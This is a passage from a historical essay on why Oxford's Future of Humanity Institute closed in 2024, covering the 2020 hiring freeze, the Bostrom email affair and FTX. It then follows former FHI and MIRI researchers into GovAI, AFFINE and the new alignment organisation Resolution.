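MIRI's leaders chose to give up their side of the division of labor, but FHI's researchers mostly wanted to carry on, and Oxford stopped them. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy barred FHI from hiring staff or raising money. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This sequence comes from FHI's closing statement. Oxford's reasons are much harder to establish, because the university has said very little about them and FHI's former staff disagree.

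### Growth before the freeze

FHI was cheap to run for its first decade. The Oxford Martin School, which James Martin's gift had created, gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers were taking a shared risk by relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. Sandberg estimated that the Martin School provided 60 percent of FHI's funding up to 2016, and that Amlin and private donors provided 20 percent each.

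FHI's funding grew substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. Its researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times what the Martin School had given in FHI's first seven years, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty's history. EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts the total from Open Philanthropy at over $20 million by July 2022, most of which must have come from these two grants.

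Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its funding, so FHI no longer had to take on insurance research to pay its bills. In 2018 FHI started a Research Scholars Programme, which let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute, and scholarships for doctoral students from across the university. Its staff grew to about 40, and by October 2019 desks filled nearly every corner of the office.

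The Faculty had to process these appointments but was poorly equipped to do so. FHI had grown larger than the Faculty itself, and most FHI researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg writes that a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent, partly because of the later freeze and partly because the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring. So FHI probably had trouble hiring, despite having the money, even before the Faculty imposed the freeze.

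In 2019, some of FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on the existential risks to FHI itself, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's (2025) book on people who work to prevent catastrophes. They put their ideas in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

### The freeze of 2020

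The freeze came in late 2020, according to Ough, and it shocked FHI despite the brainstorm. It stopped the institute from appointing staff or taking on new research scholars, and a parallel freeze stopped it from raising funds. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the hiring ban.

When FHI closed, people discussed Sandberg's report on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. The philosopher Richard Chappell wrote there that a freeze on fundraising sounded extremely unusual, since departments generally want their researchers to bring in grants. He wondered whether the university had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics.

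An anonymous commenter replied that FHI still had at least about £10 million in the bank in 2020, so a ban on raising more could not have caused its closure. The commenter apparently inferred this figure from Sandberg's remark about the unspent grant, not from any accounts. But the argument holds even if the true figure was much lower, because FHI had money that the hiring freeze prevented it from spending on new researchers.

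### How a hiring freeze emptied FHI

Most departments could survive a few years without hiring because most of their senior staff have permanent jobs. FHI extended only about 30 percent of its two- and three-year contracts, so most of its researchers soon left and had to be replaced. Under a hiring freeze, FHI kept losing researchers and could not replace them. An anonymous 2023 post, *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, described the same problem.

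A hiring freeze quickly shrinks an institute whose staff are on fixed-term contracts. As a simplified example, suppose FHI has 40 people on three-year contracts that end at an even rate, so about 13 run out each year. FHI extends four of them and nine people leave. In an ordinary year it would hire nine more and stay at 40, but under a freeze it falls to 31. With two-year contracts, 20 would run out in the first year and the institute would shrink faster.

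| Years after the freeze | Staff, if all contracts last three years | Staff, if all contracts last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 31 | 26 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |

These figures are illustrative, and the real decline was less regular. Sandberg's 30 percent is a rough estimate for a time when FHI could let someone go in the hope of finding someone better. Under a freeze, it had a strong reason to keep people, if the Faculty allowed it. But even if FHI had extended 60 percent of its three-year contracts, it would have shrunk from 40 people to 24 in three years.

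Early departures also sped up the decline. Staff had more reason to leave before their contracts ended because FHI had no visible future. In 2021 the AI governance team, FHI's largest, left the university, partly to escape the Faculty's restrictions. By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017, before most of its expansion.

According to Sandberg, the worst loss was the junior researchers. Short contracts suited them best. Chappell pointed out that such contracts put off mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent post to take one. FHI had used the contracts to take chances on unproven people, which worked well as long as it could keep recruiting. This presumably also left FHI with few researchers whose jobs would have outlasted a long freeze.

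The Faculty may not have intended any of this. According to the anonymous post, the freeze was supposed to last until FHI resolved its administrative problems, so the Faculty may have thought of it as a pause. But three years was long enough for every contract at FHI to run out at least once.

### From the freeze to the collapse of FTX

FHI first tried to bypass the Faculty. It asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

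Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He addressed his letter to Bostrom but shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. In it he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that the institute had suffered because Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university.

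The letter later reached the Faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom thought it was well-meant but estimated that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Nobody at the Faculty has described its reaction, but anyone there who already thought FHI was badly run could now cite a senior insider's written opinion.

Day-to-day administration was getting harder too. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI, had sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. When she left in June 2022, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also became unable to update its own website.

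In 2021 FHI had moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The charities' prospects looked excellent for a while because Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give enormous sums to longtermist projects, which aim to improve the distant future. During the summer of 2022 many people from the building, including some from FHI, travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. FTX collapsed that November (Ough says October), and millions of customers turned out to have been defrauded.

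The collapse damaged the reputation of effective altruism and everyone close to it. It also ended FHI's hopes of a rich new donor, though it's not clear how much FHI could have done with Bankman-Fried's money. FHI was still under a fundraising freeze and already had a large grant it could not fully use. A donation from him might have paid for a new institute outside Oxford, but would not have let FHI hire anyone at Oxford.

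### Bostrom's email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In a discussion about offensive ways of expressing things, he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He had also used a racial slur to show how most people would hear such a remark. By his account, he had apologised for the email within a day of sending it.

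Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had turned against the movement, had found the email. Bostrom had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive. He published the email himself because he wanted to "get ahead" of the discovery, The Daily Beast reported.

In the apology, Bostrom (2023) called the email idiotic and offensive. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care led to unfair inequalities, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He did not rule out that genes also contributed to differences between groups, and said the question was outside his expertise. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism was a form of eugenics. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive.

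EdCentral reported that the university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, also reported the investigation. The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. On 10 August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

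The suspension left FHI with nobody who could negotiate for it. The staff wanted the university to tell them where they stood. According to one of Ough's sources, the university refused to talk to them because FHI's future was a matter for its director. The director was not allowed to talk to them either, and a former colleague described him as a stickler for rules. So for much of 2023 the institute was losing staff and could not discuss how to stop the decline.

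### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff considered several ways of saving the institute during these years. The first was to split the director's job, so that Bostrom would lead the research and a chief executive would run everything else. This would have dealt with most of Cotton-Barratt's criticisms. The anonymous 2023 post argued that Bostrom should give up the directorship entirely but stay at FHI as a senior research fellow and at Oxford as a professor. It acknowledged his importance as a thinker but blamed him for FHI's trouble keeping staff and its tensions with the university.

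The other plans would have moved FHI out of the Faculty. FHI might have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing. It held talks about transferring to the Faculty of Physics, and it could also have left the university altogether, as its governance team had in 2021.

None of these plans succeeded. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford, understandably, since the name had done much to make their subject respectable. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough reports this only as a suspicion. Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020. FHI would then have had about 40 staff to take with it and a donor who had just made the largest gift in the Faculty's history, whereas by 2023 it had much less to move.

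Somebody close to FHI had apparently begun planning for its end before the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. A commenter in the Sandberg discussion noticed that a company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative had been on Britain's company register since August 2023, a few months before that decision. After FHI closed, Bostrom's website listed him as the company's principal researcher.

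In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, at his desk in Trajan House and told him that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the news was a relief, since he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out". Oxford's online repository received Sandberg's report on FHI's history on 12 April, four days before the institute closed.

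### Obstruction and neglect

Bostrom blamed the university. In a statement reported by the Oxford Times, he said that FHI had begun to face pressure to conform and that "there was a death by bureaucracy". Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had joined FHI as a volunteer and become one of its administrators, wrote in the discussion of Sandberg's report that "FHI died because Oxford killed it".

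All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty meant the freeze and related measures to stifle their work. Several said relations worsened in 2018, when Chris Timpson took over as chair of the Faculty. But in the same year FHI received its £13.3 million and started two programs for young researchers, which would have meant more work and more friction under any chair.

The evidence that the university was slow is stronger than the evidence that it was hostile. Jan Kulveit led a Covid forecasting project at FHI during the first wave of the pandemic, and wanted to expand it to give the whole world medium-range warnings, including of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but FHI found that it would be too difficult for the university to accept the grant, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, which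 Kulveit attributed to universities processing grants too slowly for a crisis. FHI also lost a recruit because the Faculty was slow.

The Faculty also complained that FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. It's hard to believe that such petty offences alone led to a freeze lasting more than three years. Either there were more serious problems that nobody has made public, or the Faculty overreacted, or the small offences convinced it that FHI would never follow its rules.

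Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI had caused much of its own trouble with Oxford. He handled its dealings with the Faculty for four years and was the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He wrote on the EA Forum that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and predicted that Bostrom's incompetence at managing the relationship would turn out to be the biggest single cause of its end. He said he had partly repaired relations with both the Faculty and the Martin School, at least for a time. He also objected to FHI praising its administrators for working absurd hours when it could have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary.

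Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn both knew the administration from the inside, and their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Flynn described who ended the institute and how hard his colleagues had fought to prevent it. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained how FHI came to depend on a Faculty where it had so few friends. He left well before the freeze, so his account is good evidence of how the relationship went wrong but not of what happened in 2020. He allowed that the problem might have become impossible to fix by then because both sides were so frustrated.

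Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who became a critic, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" had overridden signs of trouble. She thought stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in someone running an institute in a political environment. Bostrom does seem to have treated university politics mainly as an interruption. He protected his own time to think as carefully as his staff's, and by all accounts spent little of it on the Faculty.

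Sandberg's history otherwise blames the Faculty, so his admissions about FHI are the most telling evidence of neglect. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how they would take its messages. It also kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. These admissions don't explain why the Faculty chose a freeze, but they make it harder to believe that FHI was simply a victim.

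### What each side valued

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the underlying conflict was over what each side valued. The Faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other academics cited a lot, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom saw a similar difference in hiring. He said the Faculty would appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, appoint someone else to teach it, whereas FHI wanted to change its subjects and its people every few years.

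This explanation fits the dates rather well. Open Philanthropy's unrestricted grants of 2017 and 2018 freed FHI from its early pressure to write papers that other academics would respect, which had been one of its main reasons for doing what the Faculty valued. The freeze followed two years later. But the different standards can't explain the timing by themselves, because they had existed since 2005 and FHI and the Faculty had tolerated them for most of that time.

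In the EA Forum discussion of Sandberg's report, one reader asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with Oxford, since it was bringing the university prestige and funding. Others doubted that it was bringing prestige, and one of them argued that an institute can be very influential without making its host look good, because people may use its ideas without knowing where they came from or may be embarrassed to be associated with the institute. Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige in its early years and would later have brought Oxford more prestige than it had received.

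Governments and AI companies were starting to take FHI's subjects seriously, so if he was right, the Faculty closed the institute just as it was about to benefit from having supported it. But the Faculty might reasonably have doubted that it would ever benefit. It would be judged on its philosophy, and FHI's later influence was mostly on other fields. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't seem to have much regard for FHI. This is a second-hand impression from one unnamed person, but it is one of the few remarks from anyone at Oxford outside the institute.

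### The email, FTX and Oxford's reported reason

The freeze began in 2020. FTX collapsed about two years later, and Bostrom published his email two months after that, so neither event can have started FHI's decline. But both came before the decision of late 2023 and could have affected it by giving the Faculty, if it was undecided about lifting the freeze, two new reasons to keep it.

Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The university had also cleared him in August 2023 and let him return as director, which is some evidence that the email was not the reason. But having just cleared him, Oxford would have been unlikely to say that it was closing his institute over the same matter. The suspension probably did more damage than the email, since it took up months in which FHI might have arranged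 a transfer or a new director.

According to Bostrom, the university's actual reason was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This explanation is consistent with Sandberg's remark that the Faculty had little capacity for hiring, though Bostrom is the only source for it and it can sound like an excuse. If the Faculty's few administrators were already overwhelmed, even the ban on fundraising makes some sense, because new grants would have brought more appointments and paperwork.

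Lack of administrative capacity may well explain why the Faculty stopped FHI from growing in 2020, but it doesn't fully explain why Oxford closed what was left in 2024. By then FHI was a fraction of its former size and should have needed much less managing. Moving it to Physics or to a college would have relieved the Faculty of the work, though not necessarily the university. Oxford could also have tried to find more administrators if it had wanted to keep the institute badly enough.

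Ough found another reason for doubt. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, intended as a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Its staff were entirely new, and it paid much more attention to classical philosophy. Ough is guessing that Oxford meant it as a replacement, and a new lab with no history of quarrels might be far easier to administer. But the announcement shows that the Faculty was still willing to host work on the future of AI by other people.

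At a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, which the staff called FHI's wake, Toby Ord said that the institute's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. The sequence of events, however, suggests that the freeze was probably enough by itself, because an institute on short contracts could not survive it for long. The email, FTX and Cotton-Barratt's letter mattered mainly because they made it less likely that anyone would lift the freeze in time.

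### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in the same Faculty in 2018, is the closest comparison to FHI. It studied how to do the most good, including whether to prioritize the distant future, and employed William MacAskill, who is usually considered a co-founder of effective altruism along with Ord. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, described MacAskill as a friend of Bankman-Fried. If the Faculty had wanted to remove longtermists, or anyone touched by the FTX scandal, GPI was at least as obvious a target as FHI.

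Yet GPI was still running when FHI closed, and Ough treated it as proof that an institute of this kind could survive the Faculty's bureaucracy. He thought it was less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Its publication list supports this, with dozens of articles in peer-reviewed journals of philosophy, economics and psychology, which is what Bowerman said the Faculty valued. GPI also changed its leadership, while FHI had the same director for all of its 19 years. GPI's founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, handed over to Vivalt, from the University of Toronto, who explained the change in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

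The comparison became less clear when GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. GPI described its achievements on its final web page but gave no reason for closing. It may have lost its funding or its leading researchers, or the Faculty may no longer have wanted it. So GPI's record no longer shows that respectable academic work was enough to protect such an institute at Oxford, but nor does its closure show that the Faculty was hostile to both institutes.

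The comparison still holds in part, because another institute with strong ties to effective altruism continued in the Faculty between 2020 and 2024 while FHI declined. The Faculty therefore probably disliked something particular to FHI, such as its size, its way of working or its director.

### What Oxford has not explained

Oxford told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision". When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the general statement it had issued at the time. In it, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised FHI's important contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue the work.

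The statement contains no reason for the closure and no mention of the freeze. Timpson declined to be interviewed. Nearly everything outsiders know about the Faculty's behaviour therefore comes from people who worked at FHI, including its critics. Sandberg warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete, and Ough's account relies heavily on interviews with former staff, who could describe what the Faculty did to them but had to guess at its motives.

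The biggest gap in the public record is why the Faculty imposed the freeze in 2020 and what, if anything, it wanted FHI to do before hiring again. Apart from the anonymous post's remark about administrative problems, there is no public account of any conditions. It is therefore impossible to say whether a new chief executive or a more cooperative director could have saved FHI, or whether the Faculty had already decided.

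## Where the people and the work went

By July 2024 neither FHI's staff nor MIRI's agent foundations team had an institution to work in, but their work could still continue. Part of an institute can leave as a group and become its own organisation, usually called a spin-out, which keeps colleagues together and often keeps their donors. Researchers can also carry on individually wherever someone will pay them, keeping their knowledge but losing daily contact with each other. People who never worked at the institute can take up its questions too, though they may change them a good deal.

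FHI produced one large spin-out, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford about three years before FHI closed. MIRI's mathematicians never managed to form one. They worked separately for about two years before some of them joined a new team inside Resolution, a much larger organisation founded by other people.

### Two years without an institute

Abram Demski was one of the researchers who lost their posts. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI had announced the team's departure in June, but he had spent much of his research time since January on the discussions that led to it. He then spent more of it applying for grants and jobs, and had not yet secured any money.

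Demski opened a page on Patreon, a website where supporters can pledge a monthly sum. The highest level was apparently $50. One reader pointed out that Demski would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary, and another suggested adding a level of $10,000 a month, enough to pay a full-time researcher. Demski added a $500 level, and someone promptly signed up for it.

MIRI's leaders no longer wanted to support Demski's work, but several people, including some of his former colleagues at MIRI, had told him that he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing.

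Demski's main research program, which he calls Tiling Agents, grew out of the problem of self-trust that MIRI was studying in 2013. He studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve certain properties, such as the ones that make it safe. He also frames the question more broadly as when one intelligence can trust another, which includes an AI deciding whether to trust its successor and a person deciding whether to trust an AI.

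A reader asked whether "tiling" meant something like very accurate copying. Demski answered that an AI might keep the features that matter for safety and radically change everything else, and that copying was not the hard part. An agent can't predict in detail what something as intelligent as itself will do, so it has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of the other agent's goals.

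Demski also wanted to work more openly. He still thought some research should stay secret, roughly the kind that could make AI more dangerous, but MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling burned out. People there had assumed that if they found something good enough, "something would happen", but he had never been clear what. He also thought secrecy slowed research significantly because it cut off outside feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had expected researchers to think more freely in private, but Demski concluded nearly the opposite after working that way.

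In the discussion of the newsletter announcing the team's departure (MIRI, 2024), the LessWrong reader who had withheld an open letter was advising the researchers on how to form an organisation. The reader expected to find a charity that would handle the money for most of them, but the researchers had not agreed on a leader or an agenda. Another reader thought they shouldn't try very hard to agree and should start with an umbrella organisation for individuals. The first reader mostly accepted this.

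The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. Its organisers said researchers would probably still have to apply for funding separately, and added that they would welcome someone who could build a proper home for the field.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $165,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an early supporter of MIRI, for AFFINE's technical research. At the $10,000 a month that Demski's reader had suggested, this would support one researcher for about sixteen months. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, also lists $103,000 in 2024 for "Eisenstat Research Directions", presumably the work of Sam Eisenstat, another of MIRI's theorists. Grants of this size could support a few people but could not fund an institute.

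### Who else was doing the mathematics

Some of this research already had support outside MIRI. ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, reported in the first half of 2024 that its American sister project had hired the mathematician Alex Appel while MIRI was moving away from the subject. The sister project supports Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. In 2020, MIRI had singled out Kosoy's work as some of MIRI's most interesting.

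Part of that agenda is called infra-Bayesianism. A standard Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a list of exact hypotheses about the world and assumes that one of them is true. This is a bad assumption for an AI much smaller than the world around it, because none of the hypotheses it can hold will be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that leave parts of the world unspecified, and it plans for the worst case among the possibilities they allow. Gergely Szucs, another researcher on the project, applied the approach to the interpretation of quantum physics.

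ALTER mostly worked on policy and biological risks and was separating the mathematical work from the rest of the organisation, so MIRI's team could not simply have moved there.

Another small effort was Orthogonal, a European nonprofit devoted to agent foundations, which hoped for significant progress within months to years and meant to hire more theorists if it could afford them. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* used the term to cover any conceptual or formal study of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, a broader field than "old-school MIRI-type" work. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page includes a June 2025 post by Kosoy on a new paper about learning and a November 2025 post by Alex Altair on which systems the field might usefully study. The posts show that people kept working on the subject after MIRI stopped paying for it, though they are weak evidence of progress.

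AFFINE turned to training, and in 2026 it held a month-long seminar for thirty people, most with a scientific or technical background. Demski, Kosoy and Kaarel Hänni were among the mentors. The organisers thought the field was short of people who could work out the right questions, because AI systems were getting very good at answering questions already stated precisely. They told participants not to attempt anything they could make significant headway on in a month.

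According to AFFINE, it was surprisingly hard to convince participants that nobody would judge their output, and they kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. There were also too few good mentors, so AFFINE built an app on which participants could offer to explain topics to each other.

A month later, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. The rating suggests they enjoyed it and found it useful, but it's too early to know whether any of them will do important research. According to Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, a funding page for the project, AFFINE planned a second seminar in January, then a longer fellowship, and eventually a hub that would create research organisations. AFFINE also planned to study MIRI's old workshops.

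### The new team at Resolution

In June 2026 researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a small nonprofit, started a new organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the organisation's first name, Sequent. Two weeks after the launch its head renamed it Resolution because a friend had just started a company called Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

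Resolution's founders include Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet. Irving had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, MIRI's home city, and hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which could make it larger than FHI ever was.

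Resolution also has far more money than MIRI or FHI ever had. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was Resolution's only funder at the start. The base alone is roughly three times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI and FHI combined by July 2022. Only part of the grant will go to agent foundations, and Resolution has not said how much.

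Resolution's founders think AI companies test their systems and fix the faults they find, but have no principled way to tell in advance when their methods will fail. The founders want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. One would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level as training and data increase. Nobody has such a proof for the neural networks behind today's AI, so Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and to move real training closer to the conditions in which those guarantees hold.

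Resolution doesn't think any single approach is very likely to work, so it is pursuing several at once. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Game theory might show that honest argument is the best strategy for both, but this is useless if real training never leads the systems to that strategy. Someone who studies learning could find out whether it does, which is one reason Resolution wants game theorists and learning researchers in the same building.

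Resolution's agent foundations team has five initial members. Demski, Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant had all been at MIRI, and Jeremy Gillen and Hänni joined them. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they would continue research "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". His announcement is undated, but it uses the name Resolution, so it can't be earlier than late June 2026. By then, the three from MIRI had been away for about two years.

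One of their projects builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation to understand concepts. Condensation is about organising information so that someone can find the part they need without unpacking the rest, whereas the goal of compression is to store it in as little space as possible. If good ways of organising information tend to be similar, people might be able to recognise the concepts inside an AI as versions of their own. The team is also studying trust and legitimacy, which continues Demski's earlier work, and looking for better foundations for game theory.

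This can fairly be called a revival of MIRI's team in terms of its people and questions, but the researchers are now one group among several in an organisation with somewhat different plans. Resolution's founders want fast results because superintelligence may arrive within a few years. Gillen wrote that his team's work was unlikely to be very useful if that happened, and that he considered delaying or stopping the race generally more important than technical safety research. He therefore agrees with much of MIRI's case for changing course, but thinks it is also valuable for some people to keep working on the theory.

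Resolution responds to this mismatch by suggesting that some ideas from long-term programs such as agent foundations could have more ordinary uses in training today's language models. That may be right, but none of the projects Gillen described is aimed mainly at that.

The two sides also differ in how hopeful they are about automation. Resolution is investing heavily in AI systems that can prove theorems and run experiments, and was encouraged when such systems recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. It admits that these systems are worse than the best people at choosing which theorems to prove, and that automation may not work in time. Gillen said he joined partly to try using AI to speed up the team's research, though he wasn't sure how much it would help. Demski's experience was more encouraging. AFFINE quoted him as saying that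 with a recent version of Claude he could "just keep going and keep making progress".

Gillen had also worried that research on automating alignment might help make AI more capable in general, and so leave less time. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but he wrote that the team's decision to join was not an endorsement of everything else there.

Hiring plans also differ. Gillen's team plans to recruit experienced researchers first and take on interns and junior staff later, while Resolution as a whole said at its launch that it did not plan to train people who still needed much mentoring. These plans may be compatible, since Resolution promises its research directors substantial freedom over hiring, as FHI once gave its groups. But if the directors rarely hire beginners, the field will have to rely on efforts like AFFINE's for new researchers.

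### The Centre for the Governance of AI

FHI started its Governance of AI Program in 2017 because its researchers had concluded that solving alignment might not be enough. Someone would still have to get companies and governments to use the solution, perhaps while competitors were going faster without it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI to set up the program. He also presented its work to the British parliament and to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence.

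In 2021 the program left Oxford, which freed it from the Faculty's restrictions, and became GovAI. Dafoe, its founder, moved to DeepMind at about the same time, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been at the program's launch, later became GovAI's director. GovAI therefore continued without its founder, which FHI never had to do.

Sandberg writes that GovAI has had "great success as an independent organization". As a former colleague he may be biased, but GovAI is at least well connected. Its listed affiliates include Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND; a researcher on cyber risks at Britain's Alan Turing Institute; the head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had worked with FHI staff on a report about Britain's preparations for extreme risks; and Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy.

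This team was able to leave as a group, probably because its members shared a subject that governments increasingly wanted advice on, and because donors still had high hopes for organisations of this kind when it left. MIRI's theorists could not do the same, probably because they had no agreed leader or agenda and MIRI had just told potential donors that it no longer expected the theorists' work to succeed in time.

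GovAI took over only part of FHI's strategy research. It studies how people should govern AI, but FHI's macrostrategy also covered pandemics, the ethics of future populations, and how much a civilisation could ultimately achieve.

### FHI's other researchers

FHI had always meant to hand off some of its research topics. Sandberg compares it to a greenhouse, where researchers would show that they could make progress on a neglected topic, attract others to it, and then let it go. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's research on automation, which produced the famous estimate that 47 percent of jobs might be at risk, began in a program connected with FHI and continued in other programs at the Oxford Martin School. FHI's research on insurance models moved to another Oxford institute.

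AI Impacts studies expert opinion on how AI will develop. According to Ough, it grew out of a project that Katja Grace began with Owain Evans and others at FHI, and MIRI later sponsored it. MIRI thus supported strategy research, which was supposed to be FHI's side of the division.

When FHI closed, its best-known researchers went in different directions. This is what they were doing in 2024.

| Researcher | Work after FHI |
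|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative |
| Toby Ord | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
| Anders Sandberg | Long-term futures at the new Mimir Center, and a book on the physical limits of civilisation |
| Stuart Armstrong | Co-founder and chief mathematician of a company trying to build safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | AI governance and strategy |

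All five were still working on subjects they had studied at FHI, so the closure separated them from each other more than it interrupted their careers. Bostrom had also published *Deep Utopia*, a book about life after superintelligence has gone well. He told Ough that this did not mean he had become more optimistic. He explained that describing the dangers had been urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*, and that he now had time to describe what could go well. He thought *Deep Utopia* might be his last book, because books take years and he expected AGI soon.

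Other former staff had joined AI companies, which could give researchers far more equipment than Oxford could. Jan Leike helped develop the method of training AI on people's judgments of its answers, which became standard for chatbots, and later led alignment research at OpenAI. He complained that his team there struggled to get enough computing power, and he later left for Anthropic. MIRI reported in the same newsletter that announced its split from its theorists that OpenAI had disbanded the team after Leike and his co-leader left.

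Some of this work continues in Oxford. The Martin School has an AI Governance Initiative, where a visiting fellow is developing research on AI and the financial system. James Martin's gift, which paid for FHI's first years, has thus helped create a place for Ord to continue his work. The Faculty has its new lab on AI and human flourishing, and Forethought, a newer nonprofit in the city, studies how society might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. All three concentrate on AI, so they cover a narrower range of subjects than FHI did.

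### What nobody has replaced

For years, FHI had let philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and biologists work together on almost any large question without having to teach. Sandberg often did not reach his office in the morning because colleagues drew him into conversations on the way.

This made possible, for example, a paper by Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand. While considering whether a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, they noticed that the chance of a mistake in a safety calculation can be much larger than the risk being calculated. Suppose physicists put the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong, and the true risk in those cases is one in ten thousand. The overall risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure. The problem belongs partly to physics and partly to the theory of knowledge,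 and it applies to any estimate that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

Sharing an office also helped in practical ways. In early 2020, FHI's biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus and warned colleagues in other fields to prepare to work from home.

Resolution comes closest to recreating FHI's office, since it wants talented people with different approaches in the same building, talking regularly. But they will all work on alignment, and they are in a hurry. AFFINE's seminar had some of FHI's atmosphere, including the belief that people did their best thinking around a whiteboard, but it lasted only a month. MIRI's 2017 research program does not seem to have a successor either, which is unsurprising because outsiders never saw most of it.

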